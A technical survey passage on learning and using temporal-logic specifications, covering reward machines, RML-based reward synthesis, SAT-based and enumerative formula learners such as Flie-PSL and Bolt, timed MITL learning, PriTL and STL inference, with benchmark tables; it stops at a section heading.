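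Reward machines handle infinite behaviour better without a discount factor. Shao cites a 2024 result by Le and others that translates LTL objectives into long-run average rewards, provided the reward may use finite memory. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) likewise uses nondeterministic reward machines to encode automata for omega-regular languages. Both results are consistent with the finding that limit-average rewards cannot express everything LTL can, because that finding concerns rewards without memory. If two routes lead to the same final loop, memoryless rewards give both the same average, whereas a reward machine that records the route can give a reward of 1 at every step in the loop after one route and 0 after the other.

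### Counting without a limit

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot express the task "do A any number of times, then B the same number of times". If a machine has k states, then among the counts of A from 1 to k+1, two different counts, i and j, must lead to the same state. If the machine rewards i B's after i A's, it also rewards i B's after j A's, even though the counts differ. PSL has the same limit because each of its formulas can be translated into a finite automaton.

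Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build rewards from a language that can store values. In the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), an event is a set of named values, such as a move with direction "north" and distance 3. A specification combines patterns for events by sequence, choice, repetition, intersection and interleaving, and may contain variables. The reward construction repeats four steps:

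1. The monitor matches the latest event against the patterns and stores any values in variables.
2. It rewrites the specification into what must still happen, as formula progression does.
3. It gives one of four verdicts: true, false, currently true or currently false. The last two can still change.
4. A separate component computes the reward from the verdict and the remaining specification. The agent receives the remaining specification as part of its state.

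The counting task starts from A(1) and needs two definitions, here in simplified notation:

A(n) = a ∘ (A(n+1) ∨ B(n−1))
B(n) = b ∘ B(n−1) if n > 0, and b otherwise.

After the first a, the remaining specification is A(2) ∨ B(0), so either another a or a single b may follow. After a second a, it is A(3) ∨ B(1), where B(1) stands for two b's. The first b rules out further a's and leaves B(0), which requires exactly one more b.

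Donnelly and colleagues also describe RML as more expressive than LTL, by another definition of expressiveness. They compare the verdicts that monitors can reach on finite prefixes. Under this definition, LTL formulas such as G F recharge and G F deliver count as the same, because their monitors return "?" on every finite prefix.

### What the experiments measured

In the main experiment, an agent moves on a grid with letters. Square A shows a number N, and the agent must then visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. It fails if it visits a letter out of order. Donnelly and colleagues tested N from 1 to 10, with 20 runs per value, and compared RML with counting reward automata, which are reward machines with counters.

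The agent with the RML specification learned the task for every N. The counting automata worked only up to N = 3, because the researchers had defined them only for the numbers 1 to 3. For those numbers, the agent learned faster with RML than with the automata and standard Q-learning, but slower than with the automata and a variant of Q-learning that also learns from what would have happened in other machine states. The reward schemes also differed, so the differences in speed can't be attributed to the language alone.

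Because N was limited to 10, an ordinary reward machine with a few dozen states could also express the task. The experiment therefore shows that RML saves the engineer from listing every value of N, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn tasks that need more than finite memory.

A second experiment fixed N at 1 and trained for 1,000 episodes. Agents that could see the remaining specification learned to succeed every time, with or without rewards for intermediate steps. RMLGym, an earlier system that uses RML verdicts but hides the remaining specification from the agent, did not learn the task reliably. Its agent could not see why stepping on C sometimes led to success and sometimes to failure.

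The third comparison was of the number of branches in a specification. In the task, the agent observes A some number of times and then B, and must go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues report M branches for reward machines and counting automata, and a constant number for RML. Counting automata don't seem to need M branches, because the automaton could set a counter to M−1 at the first A and subtract 1 at each later A until it reaches zero, so it would only have to test for zero. Although the RML specification is short, the formula printed for M = 3 mistakenly swaps C and D.

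### What the extra memory costs

The remaining specification can take infinitely many forms, because a counter has no upper limit. Tabular Q-learning stores a value for every combination of state and action, and is guaranteed to converge only if there are finitely many combinations, as there are in the experiments. For larger tasks, Donnelly and colleagues suggest feeding the counter to a neural network as a number, but this does not restore the guarantee. It is also unknown exactly what RML can express and which questions about its specifications an algorithm can decide.

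Some algorithms for LTL objectives have proofs of optimality, but these guarantees are hard to use. Shao notes that it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the proofs depend, and that the algorithms need a great deal of data.

Rewards added to speed up learning can also change how policies rank. In the main RML experiment, the agent earned 100 for completing the task and 10 whenever the remaining specification changed. For N = 10, a complete run has 13 such changes and earns 230, ignoring discounting and a small exploration bonus. A policy that always stops after the ninth D earns 120 and never completes the task. A policy that completes the task in half of all runs and makes no progress in the rest earns 115 on average. The second policy is better by the formula alone, but the first earns more training reward.

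## How is a specification learned from recorded runs?

Engineers who cannot write a specification by hand may have recordings of good and bad runs. A program can search for a formula that separates the good runs from the bad. Ammons, Bodík and Larus named this field specification mining in 2002, and early tools looked for a few fixed patterns such as (ab)*, in which a and b alternate. According to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025), the first tool to support all LTLf formulas was Texada, in 2015. Its users had to supply a template for the formula, which is hard to do without already understanding the data.

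Later learning algorithms need no template. Their input is a sample of a finite set P of positive traces and a finite set N of negative traces, with no trace in both. A formula is consistent with the sample if every trace in P satisfies it and every trace in N violates it. The algorithm must find a consistent formula of the smallest possible size. This is called passive learning because the algorithm receives the sample once and cannot query a teacher about further traces.

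### Why the formula has to be small

Without the size requirement, the task is trivial, and LTL is always enough. Any two different traces differ at some first step, so a formula can point to that step with next-operators and state what is true there. Let φ(a, b) be such a formula, true on the positive trace a and false on the negative trace b. Roy and colleagues combine these formulas as follows:

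1. For each positive trace a, join φ(a, b) for all negative traces b with "and". The result is true on a and false on every negative trace.
2. Join the results for all positive traces with "or".

*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) gives the same formula. The survey by Neider and Roy swaps "and" and "or", which doesn't work in general. For example, if one positive trace has p only at step 0, the other has p only at step 1, and the negative trace never has p, the survey's version becomes p ∧ X p, which both positive traces violate. If one finite trace is a prefix of another, the formula also has to test whether a next step exists.

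LTL can therefore fit any untimed sample that PSL can fit, but PSL can offer a shorter formula, which is easier to read and may generalize better to new traces. Timed recordings are different, because two of them can contain the same propositions in the same order and differ only in timing.

Suppose a robot has to check its battery at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. As before, T(i) is the trace with a check, p, at every step except step i. The sample has the positive traces T(4), T(5) and T(7) and the negative traces T(3) and T(6). With X³ for three next-operators in a row, these four formulas are all consistent with it:

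- **List of differences:** (X³p ∧ X⁴¬p) ∨ (X³p ∧ X⁵¬p) ∨ (X³p ∧ X⁶p), of size 18.
- **Smallest LTL formula:** X³p ∧ X⁶p, of size 8. By Wolper's theorem, separating T(6) from T(7) takes six nested next-operators. The only formula of size 7 with that many is X⁶p, which T(3) satisfies.
- **Short PSL formula:** (p ∘ p ∘ p)* ↦ X p, of size 6.
- **The actual rule:** (true[\*3])* ∘ true ↦ p, of size 7 if "true" counts as one symbol.

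The table applies the first three to traces outside the sample, with errors in bold.

| Missing checks | Actual rule | List of differences | Smallest LTL formula | Short PSL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 8 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| steps 4 and 6 | violated | **satisfied** | violated | **satisfied** |
| step 9 | violated | **satisfied** | **satisfied** | violated |

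The list of differences produces the most errors. The smallest LTL formula is better, but it requires nothing after step 6. The short PSL formula continues the count past step 6, but only until the first missing check, so it does not detect the second gap in the middle row.

Adding that middle trace to the negative examples rules out the short PSL formula. The actual rule is still consistent with the examples and is shorter than any consistent LTL formula. A learner might still return (true[\*3])* ↦ X p, which has the same size but doesn't require a check at step 0. Only a negative trace that lacks this first check can rule it out.

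### Turning the search into a Boolean problem

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) introduced a way to find smallest LTL formulas with a SAT solver, which finds values of Boolean variables that make a propositional formula true or proves that none exist. Roy and colleagues extended the method to PSL in 2020. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their program builds a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when some PSL formula of size n is consistent with the sample. It stops at the first n for which the solver finds a solution, so the result has the smallest possible size. The search always ends because the list of differences is a consistent formula.

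The program represents a PSL formula as a directed graph with one node for each distinct subformula or subexpression. For example, (p ∘ q) ↦ X q has five nodes, because both occurrences of q share one. The nodes have numbers from 1 to n, children have lower numbers than their parents, and node n is the whole formula. Two groups of variables describe the graph:

- x(k, λ) is true if node k has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
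- l(k, c) and r(k, c) are true if node c is the left or right child of node k.

Constraints ensure that every node has exactly one label and the right kinds of children. For example, the triggers operator must have a regular expression on the left and a formula on the right.

Two more groups of variables, with a separate copy for each trace, describe what the formula means on the sample:

- y(i, k) is true if the formula at node k holds at step i.
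- z(i, j, k) is true if the expression at node k matches the segment from step i up to, but not including, step j.

For each possible label, a constraint connects a node's values with those of its children, for example:

- **X with child c:** y(i, k) equals y(i+1, c). At the last stored step, it equals the value of c at the start of the loop.
- **∘ with children c and d:** z(i, j, k) is true if some step t between i and j makes both z(i, t, c) and z(t, j, d) true.
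- **↦ with children c and d:** y(i, k) is true if, for every j > i where z(i, j, c) is true, d holds at step j−1.

Finally, y(0, n) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one.

### A tiny example

Let the positive trace be ∅ followed by {p} forever, and the negative trace ∅, ∅ followed by {p} forever.

For n = 1, the only candidate is p. It would have to hold at step 0 of the positive trace, but it is false there, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

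For n = 2, node 1 is still p, and node 2 is an operator applied to it. The solver can set x(2, X) and l(2, 1) to true, which describes the formula X p. The constraints then determine all the y variables:

| Trace | Step | y(step, 1), for p | y(step, 2), for X p |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0 | false | **true** |
| positive | 1 (loop) | true | true |
| negative | 0 | false | **false** |
| negative | 1 | false | true |
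| negative | 2 (loop) | true | true |

Consistency requires the two values in bold. No other two-node formula works. For example, ¬p is true at the start of both traces, and p ↦ p is true on every trace. The program therefore returns X p.

### Why the loop has to be unrolled

The y variables need only one copy of a trace's loop, because a formula's value at a step depends only on the rest of the trace, which is the same in every round. Whether a segment matches also depends on its length, which grows with each round.

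Roy and colleagues illustrate this with the formula (true ∘ true)* ↦ p, which requires p to hold at the end of every nonempty prefix of even length. Their trace is ∅, {p}, followed by ∅ forever. With one copy of the loop, the stored steps are ∅, {p}, ∅. The only such prefix ends at step 1 (counting from 0), where p holds, so the formula seems to be true. A second copy adds step 3, where the prefix of length 4 ends and p does not hold, so the formula is false.

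They prove that 2ⁿ + 1 copies are always enough for a formula of size n. The reason is that sufficiently long matches add no new conditions:

1. Take an automaton with m states for the regular expression. As it reads the loop v, note its state and its position in v after each step. There are only m·|v| such pairs.
2. If a match runs through more than m copies of the loop, some pair occurs twice. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter match that ends at the same position in the loop.
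3. The formula to the right of the triggers operator has the same value at both end points. Checking the shorter match is therefore enough.
4. One more copy covers segments that start inside the loop. The total is m + 1 copies, and m is at most 2ⁿ.

The bound is correct, but the last step of its proof needs a correction. In their appendix, Roy and colleagues use a deterministic automaton, which can have more than 2ⁿ states when subexpressions share nodes. For example, the pattern true* ∘ p ∘ true[\*16] needs only nine nodes, because repeated doubling builds the 16 steps, but its smallest deterministic automaton has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 states. A nondeterministic automaton with at most 2ⁿ states always exists, and the cutting argument also works for nondeterministic automata.

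It also takes a lot of computation. For a formula with n = 7 nodes, a trace with a start of 5 steps and a loop of 10 unrolls to 1,295 steps, which contain about 840,000 segments. Each node that might be a regular expression needs a z variable for every segment, while a node that can only be an LTL formula needs just 15 y variables. The program therefore limits regular expressions to m of the n nodes, and tries every m before it increases n. Roy and colleagues suggest reducing the unrolling by restricting the permitted expressions.

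### What the PSL learner achieved in 2020

Roy and colleagues compared their tool, Flie-PSL, with Neider and Gavran's LTL learner on two collections of samples. The first contained 1,217 samples that Neider and Gavran had generated from common LTL properties. Roy and colleagues generated the second, 390 samples, from typical PSL formulas such as (p₁ ∘ p₂)* ↦ q. These samples had between 10 and 500 traces, each with a start and loop totalling at most 15 steps. Each learner had 30 minutes per sample on one processor core.

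| Share of samples that timed out | 1,217 LTL samples | 390 PSL samples |
|---|---|---|
| PSL learner | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| LTL learner | 24.8% | 53.6% |

The LTL learner finished slightly more often even on the PSL samples, as expected if LTL can fit any sample. The benefit of PSL was in the formulas learned. On the PSL samples, Flie-PSL returned a formula with regular expressions in 68 cases, and in 40 cases it recovered the exact formula used to generate the sample. Overall, its formula was smaller than the LTL learner's in 52 cases. In 25 cases Flie-PSL was also faster, because it could stop at a smaller formula size.

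Flie-PSL solved about 170 of the PSL samples, so in roughly 100 of them the smallest formula it found was ordinary LTL. A short LTL formula can fit a sample from a PSL rule by coincidence, or because the rule did not need regular expressions. The recovery rate of 40 out of 390 is low mainly because more than half of the runs timed out. These figures come from a 2020 Python prototype, so they are weak evidence of how fast a PSL learner could be today.

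### Enumeration instead of a solver

Since then, most speed gains have come from programs that generate formulas directly, from small to large. Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) run this search on a graphics processor in *LTL learning on GPUs*. Bathie and colleagues call the method the VFB algorithm, after its inventors, and explain why it is fast.

For each formula and each finite trace, the program stores one bit per step, which is 1 if the formula holds there. On the trace aabaa, the proposition a has the bits 11011. Shifting them one place to the left gives 10110, the bits for X a under the strong next. "And", "or" and "not" are single operations on whole rows of bits. F needs only a few rounds, each of which shifts the current row to the left and combines the shifted copy with the row by "or". The proposition b has the bits 00100. A round with a shift of one gives 01100, and a second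 with a shift of two gives 11100, the correct bits for F b. Six such rounds are enough for traces of up to 64 steps.

If two formulas have the same bits on the whole sample, the program keeps only one of them, because swapping one for the other inside a larger formula doesn't change the larger formula's bits. This loses no solutions, but the number of different bit tables still grows exponentially. Bathie and colleagues found that full enumeration could not get much further than formulas of size 8.

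### Bolt and Boolean set cover

At that point, their tool, Bolt, switches to combining the formulas it has already generated, using only "and" and "or". It represents each formula as the set of sample traces that satisfy it, so the problem is to build the set P from these sets by intersection and union. Bathie and colleagues call this problem Boolean set cover.

In the battery example, every trace in the sample except T(3) satisfies X³p, and every trace except T(6) satisfies X⁶p. The traces that satisfy both formulas are exactly those in P, so X³p ∧ X⁶p is a solution.

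Leaving out temporal operators in this phase has two advantages:

- **Less to store.** Bolt needs only one bit per formula and trace, for the value at the first step. Many formulas that differ later in a trace now become interchangeable. In a test on 780 tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.54 on average.
- **More to discard.** One formula dominates another if it is no larger and correctly classifies at least the same traces. In the example, p dominates X⁴p. Both wrongly accept T(3) and T(6), but X⁴p also rejects the positive trace T(4) and is longer. Replacing X⁴p with p in any combination of "and" and "or" can therefore do no harm.

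A solution exists if and only if, for every pair of positive and negative traces, some available formula is true on the positive trace and false on the negative one. The list of differences works under the same condition. Finding the smallest combination is much harder, so Bolt keeps only the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If this fails, it splits the sample into smaller parts, solves them separately and joins the results. Bolt therefore doesn't guarantee the smallest formula.

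### The newest benchmark results

Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 tasks with finite traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps, and gave each tool 60 seconds per task. They compared Bolt with Scarlet, the leading earlier tool for CPUs. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) introduced Scarlet. Scarlet searches only part of LTLf, but it can return a first solution early and then look for smaller ones.

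| Type of task | Number of tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Random conjunctions | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
| Events in a fixed order, using nested "until" | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Several events, each at some point | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| One positive trace and many near-copies as negatives | 500 | 3 | 304 |

Bolt solved 92% of the tasks and Scarlet solved 74%. More than half of the tasks are random conjunctions, which both tools usually solve. Without them, Bolt solved 85% and Scarlet 53%. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the benchmarks, and its formula was no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. Scarlet did better when the rule was a list of events that must each happen at some point, the kind of formula it was designed to find.

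The GPU tool cannot process traces of 64 steps or more, but it solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks with shorter traces, while Bolt solved 10,259. Bolt runs on a single processor core, so the comparison reflects the hardware as well as the algorithms. The two tools also use different operators, so their formula sizes are hard to compare.

Enumeration has a further advantage when a program needs every consistent formula instead of just one. A SAT solver can describe the same formula in several ways, and the program has to exclude each description before it can find a different formula. In November 2026, Roy and Huang compared the two methods inside a learner for LTLf that keeps all consistent candidates. For target formulas of size 7, the learner took 8.8 seconds with enumeration and 22.4 seconds with a SAT solver. Enumeration was faster at every size they tested, but the solver can save memory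 when there are very many candidates.

### Wrong labels and missing negatives

An exact learner treats every label as correct. If one of 100 traces has the wrong label, the formula has to fit that label too, and may become longer or miss the real pattern. Neider and Roy describe learners that instead minimise the share of misclassified traces. Gaglione and others do this with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all mandatory constraints and as many optional ones as possible. The mandatory constraints ensure that the formula is well formed, and the optional ones require it to classify each trace correctly.

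Neural networks are another option for noisy data. *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding* (Wan et al., 2024) presents a network whose parameters correspond one-to-one to LTLf formulas, so a user can read the learned formula directly from the trained network. Wan et al. report up to 7% better accuracy than earlier methods. Neider and Roy list no guarantees for the neural learners in their survey, so such a learner may fail to find a consistent formula when one exists. It is easy to check whether the learned formula fits the sample, but harder to prove that no smaller formula does.

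Sometimes only positive traces are available, for example because recording a crash would be dangerous. The smallest consistent formula is then "true", which is useless. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) therefore sets a maximum size and looks for a formula that every positive trace satisfies, with no strictly stronger formula within the size limit that they all satisfy too.

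### Has anyone gone beyond LTL since?

There seems to be no published successor to Flie-PSL and no learner for linear dynamic logic (LDL). *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (Roy, 2024) covers PSL alongside LTL and MTL, but all twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of learners are for LTL or parts of it. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) also uses LTL on finite traces. The 2022 paper on positive examples lists LDL as future work, and Bathie and colleagues named regular expressions as a natural next use of Boolean set cover.

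Hardware verification is a partial exception. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, which covers research from 2000 to 2024, focuses on LTL but includes tools that generate SystemVerilog Assertions, which also support regular expressions.

The VFB algorithm can work with any operator whose value a program can compute from the values of its parts, so it could in principle include the triggers operator. The main obstacle is memory. On a trace of 64 steps, a formula needs 64 bits, but a regular expression needs 2,145, one for each segment of the trace, including the empty ones. An enumerative PSL learner still looks feasible, because finite traces would avoid the exponential unrolling and a GPU search for regular expressions has existed since 2023.

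Until one exists, an engineer can learn a rule that counts in two ways. They can learn a finite automaton, which may be harder to read than a formula, or add the count to the traces as a proposition, like q earlier. If the proposition "third" holds at every third step, starting with step 0, an LTL learner can fit the battery sample with G(third → p), which has size 4. The engineer has to guess the period first, or add a proposition for each plausible period.

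## Can timed and probabilistic specifications be learned?

An LTL learner can also learn deadlines from added propositions, as in the scheduler example, but the engineer would have to guess the time bounds. Ho and colleagues wrote a program that finds the bounds in the data, adds the matching propositions and then runs an ordinary LTL learner. The resulting formulas are in MITL with past operators and Pnueli modalities.

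### Finding a time bound in the data

The program starts with pairs of traces, one positive and one negative, that differ only in their timing. For each pair, it looks for a pivot, which is a pair of events whose distance in time falls on different sides of a whole number in the two traces.

In the paper's example, each trace has four events, and p is false at the first event and true at the other three.

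| Trace | Delays between events | Times of the events |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.5, 2.6, 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 4.1, 5.6 |
| Negative A | 1.2, 2.6, 1.5 | 0, 1.2, 3.8, 5.3 |
| Negative B | 1.5, 2.6, 1.2 | 0, 1.5, 4.1, 5.3 |

No single delay gives a pivot, because 1.2 and 1.5 both lie between 1 and 2, but sums of two delays do. The time from the first event to the third is 4.1 in the positive trace and 3.8 in negative A. The time from the second event to the fourth is 4.1 in the positive trace and 3.8 in negative B. In both cases, the whole number 4 lies between the two times.

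The program turns these pivots into two formulas. O[0,4] φ means that φ holds now or held at some event in the last 4 time units.

1. φ₁ = O[0,4] ¬p. At the third event, φ₁ is false in the positive trace, because the only event without p was 4.1 time units ago. In negative A it was 3.8 time units ago, so φ₁ is true. This does not help with negative B, where the first three events have the same times as in the positive trace.
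2. φ₂ = O[0,4] φ₁. In the positive trace, φ₁ last held at the second event, which is 4.1 time units before the fourth, so φ₂ is false at the fourth event. In negative B the same distance is 3.8, so φ₂ is true there. It is also true in negative A, where φ₁ held at the third event.

The program then adds the values of φ₁ and φ₂ to every event, deletes the times and passes the traces to Bolt. Bolt returns F ¬φ₂, or written out,

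F ¬O[0,4] O[0,4] ¬p.

In words, there is an event from which two backward jumps of at most 4 time units each cannot reach an event without p.

Ho and colleagues adapted this example from work on learning timed regular expressions. The learner in that work cannot solve it because the two time spans overlap, and a timed regular expression needs intersection to limit both. That learner does not support intersection.

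### Timing rules hidden behind other differences

In most samples, the positive and negative traces differ in their propositions, so an LTL learner could find a consistent formula that ignores time even if a deadline determined the labels. The program therefore also compares traces after hiding some of the propositions.

For example, suppose a positive trace contains p, p₁, p₂ and q in that order, and a negative one contains p, q₁, p₂ and q. Hiding p₁ and q₁ makes the two sequences identical. If p₂ comes 3 time units after p in the positive trace and 6 after it in the negative one, the program has found a possible deadline.

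A large sample can produce many such candidates. The program adds them one at a time and can prioritize those that separate many pairs, since a time bound that separates only one pair may reflect a coincidence in the sample. If no single deadline separates a pair, the program uses a Pnueli modality to count events within a window. An optional last step removes propositions not needed to separate the pairs.

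### When a consistent timed formula exists

Ho and colleagues prove that their method is complete, meaning that if any formula of the extended MITL is consistent with the sample, the added propositions are enough to express one. They also state that such a formula exists if and only if some timed automaton accepts all the positive traces and rejects all the negative ones. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that it can reset and compare with whole numbers. Timed automata are more expressive than the extended MITL in general, but the extra expressiveness does not help to separate the positive and negative traces in a finite sample.

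The condition excludes samples in which the timing differences are too small. Suppose three events are 0.4 and 0.7 time units apart in a positive trace, and 0.3 and 0.9 apart in a negative one. All four delays are below 1 and both sums are between 1 and 2, so there is no pivot. Multiplying all times by 10 solves this, because the first delays in the two traces become 4 and 3. The engineer therefore has to choose a precision before learning starts.

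The "if and only if" also requires every trace to begin with an event at time 0, as the traces in the worked example do. A timed automaton can distinguish a first event at time 0.5 from one at time 1.5, but under the paper's definitions a formula measures only the time between events. Adding a start event at time 0 to every trace fixes this.

### How the timed formulas did on new traces

On samples of up to 15 positive and 15 negative traces from a small timed automaton, the program always finished in less than a second. On samples from four common patterns, such as G(¬p → F[0,2] q), it took at most 17.5 seconds. These patterns contain two to four operators, but the learned formulas had about 9 on average, or 11 if the program did not hide propositions. The program can thus separate the traces without recovering the rule in its simplest form. Ho and colleagues cite times of 10 to 5,400 seconds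 for an earlier solver-based method on the same patterns, but that method solves a different problem because it looks for minimal formulas with a limited look-ahead.

The hardest test used a controller for a railway gate. The positive traces came from a timed automaton of the controller, and the negative ones from a copy without its time limits. The researchers tested the learned formulas on 10,000 new traces of up to 19 events, half of them positive. The table shows the share that the formulas classified correctly:

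| Training traces of each kind | Up to 10 events | Up to 15 events | Up to 19 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 78.6% | 90.9% | 83.9% |
| 75 | 83.6% | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 80.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the formulas captured much of the timing, but even the best one misclassified about one trace in 18. In the last column, accuracy fell slightly as the sample grew, although these training traces were as long as the test traces. Mislabelling may be one reason, because a trace generated without time limits can meet the limits by chance.

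The formulas for the gate are also hard to read, averaging 37 operators. The added propositions are more informative. With 750 traces of each kind and up to 10 events per trace, these propositions included deadlines of 2, 3, 7 and 12 time units, all time limits in the controller. Longer traces also produced bounds such as 36 and 62, which Ho and colleagues attribute to delays adding up over several rounds.

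Removing unneeded propositions lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings, in one case from 83.9% to 65.0%, and increased the average formula size to about 64 operators. Bolt needs this step for large samples, however. It failed on 300 traces of each kind when the step was left out, but could handle 600, though not 750, when it was included.

### Learning probabilistic formulas from policies

Labelled runs are poor examples for learning a rule such as P≥0.99(G ¬hole), because a good policy occasionally falls into a hole and a bad one sometimes avoids them all. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) therefore label whole policies instead. They combine each policy with a model of the environment that gives the probability of each action's outcomes. This produces a Markov chain, from which a program can calculate the probability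 that a run satisfies a given LTL formula.

Their tool, PriTL, receives a set of positive chains and a set of negative ones. It searches for a formula that is true of all the positive chains and false of all the negative ones, in three stages:

1. **Enumeration.** PriTL generates LTL formulas from small to large and skips redundant ones such as F F a. In the experiments, it nested temporal operators at most two deep.
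2. **Threshold search.** For each formula φ, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability of φ in every chain. PriTL compares the lowest probability among the positive chains with the highest among the negative ones. If the positive value is higher by more than 0.05, PriTL returns P>θ(φ), where θ is the midpoint between the two.
3. **Boolean combination.** If no formula of the current size passes, PriTL gives each useful formula the threshold that classifies the most chains correctly. It then takes the ten formulas with the best balance of accuracy and size, and joins them to the others with "and" or "or".

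The tolerance of 0.05 prevents the tool from reporting incidental differences. In the paper's office example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to the office. A good policy might reach the office with probability 0.94 and two bad ones with probabilities 0.95 and 1, because the good policy takes a more slippery route. In that case, the good policy is good for some reason other than reaching the office.

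### The Frozen Lake experiments

Frozen Lake is an 8-by-8 grid with holes and two campsites, a and b. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction with probability one third and otherwise slides sideways. For each row of the table, Roy and colleagues trained 10 policies on the correct task and 10 on one or two incorrect tasks.

| Correct task | Incorrect task or tasks | Learned formula | Time (s) |
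|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬hole | F a | P>0.76(G ¬hole) | 1.8 |
| F a ∧ G ¬hole | F a; G ¬hole | P>0.76(¬hole U a) | 3.4 |
| F G a ∧ G ¬hole | F a ∧ G ¬hole | P>0.49(F G a) or, equally good, P>0.49(G F a) | 4.9 |
| G F a ∧ G F ¬a ∧ G ¬hole | F G a ∧ G ¬hole | P>0.5(G F ¬a) | 3.9 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬hole | F a ∧ G ¬hole; F b ∧ G ¬hole | P>0.5(F a) ∧ P>0.99(F b) | 24.1 |

The learned formulas describe how the two groups of policies differ rather than the task itself. The formula in the first row omits campsite a because both groups learned to reach it, so a policy that stands still in a safe place would satisfy the formula. The formula in the last row omits the holes because both groups avoid them.

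The thresholds also depend on the negative examples. All positive policies in the first row fulfil their task with probability above 0.99, so a midpoint of 0.76 means that the best negative policy avoids the holes with probability just over one half. Any threshold between these two values would fit the sample equally well, so 0.76 is not an estimate of how safe a policy should be.

PriTL spent almost all of the 24.1 seconds in the last row calculating probabilities. It checked 476 formulas, about 7% of the 7,314 possible formulas up to that size.

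In a second experiment, both groups of policies had the same task, but the negative policies came from an earlier stage of training and succeeded less often. One task was to reach a and then b, written F(a ∧ F b). PriTL learned P>0.97(F b) from 10 policies and P>0.94(F a) ∧ P>0.97(F b) from larger samples. Neither formula requires a to come before b, presumably because the weaker policies failed to reach the targets rather than reaching them in the wrong order.

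### When PriTL finds nothing

Roy and colleagues also compared two versions of a protocol in which parties A and B exchange secrets bit by bit. The versions differ only in the order of the bits. With up to five secrets, PriTL learned that B is more likely to obtain one of A's secrets first in one version than in the other. The threshold in the learned formula rose from 0.88 to 0.97 as the number of secrets grew. With six or seven secrets, PriTL found no formula.

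The rising threshold suggests that the two versions become harder to separate as the number of secrets grows. No probability exceeds 1, so a midpoint of 0.97 means that the versions' probabilities differ by at most about 0.06, just above the tolerance of 0.05. With more secrets, the difference probably fell below that tolerance. PriTL searched all single-threshold formulas up to size 6, so none of these separates the versions by more than the tolerance, but it tried only some combinations of formulas.

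### Why PriTL needs a model of the environment

PriTL can calculate exact probabilities because the transition probabilities of Frozen Lake are known and each sample contains only about 900 to 3,200 states in total. There is usually no such model for a robot trained in a physics simulator or a real warehouse.

Sampled runs could replace the exact calculation for some formulas, but many would be needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.025 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs per policy. A search that tests hundreds of formulas on the same runs needs more, since each additional formula is another chance for an error. No finite number of steps can determine whether a run satisfies a formula such as G F a, so sampling would need further assumptions about the policy and the environment.

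### Learning STL from labelled signals

A learner for real-valued signals must find a formula structure, time bounds, and thresholds for the measurements. Early methods filled in the numbers in a user-supplied template. Later methods also found the structure, using decision trees or enumeration.

Many recent methods train the formula like a neural network. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one called TLINet. Training adjusts the formula so that its satisfaction margin is positive on positive signals and negative on negative ones. For a set of ship movements, the paper's refined version of TLINet returned F[25,26](x ≤ 38.6) ∧ G[11,12](y ≥ 24.1), which limits the ship's position during two short time windows.

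Other approaches avoid searching for a formula from scratch. *Guided by Stars* (2025) generates a fixed set of STL formulas and trains a classifier on how well signals satisfy them. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose the structure of several formulas from a video of a successful behaviour. It then sets the thresholds and time bounds using successful robot runs, and discards formulas that other successful runs do not support.

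A signal classifier can be accurate even if its formulas describe the classes badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, learned one formula per class. Each signal should satisfy the formula of its own class and violate all the others. The table compares accuracy with how often this happened on test data:

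| Data | Classes | Classified correctly | Satisfied only the right formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship movements | 3 | 96.0% | 79.7% |
| Synthetic paths | 7 | 99.5% | 69.5% |
| Robot-arm tasks | 12 | 89.5% | 56.8% |

The classifier compares margins, so it can choose the right class even when the signal violates every formula. If a recording of a robot rotating an object violates the "rotate" formula by 0.02 and all the others by 0.3, the classifier chooses "rotate". In the robot-arm data, no test recording of a rotation satisfied the "rotate" formula, because the formula's height limit was slightly outside the range of the recorded movements, but the classifier still recognised 71% of the rotations. A monitor using only this formula would have rejected all of them.

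Wang and colleagues point to a different problem in the synthetic data, where some classes meet all the requirements of others. A formula that fully describes the less demanding class is also true of the more demanding one, so it cannot separate the two.

### Traces with recording errors

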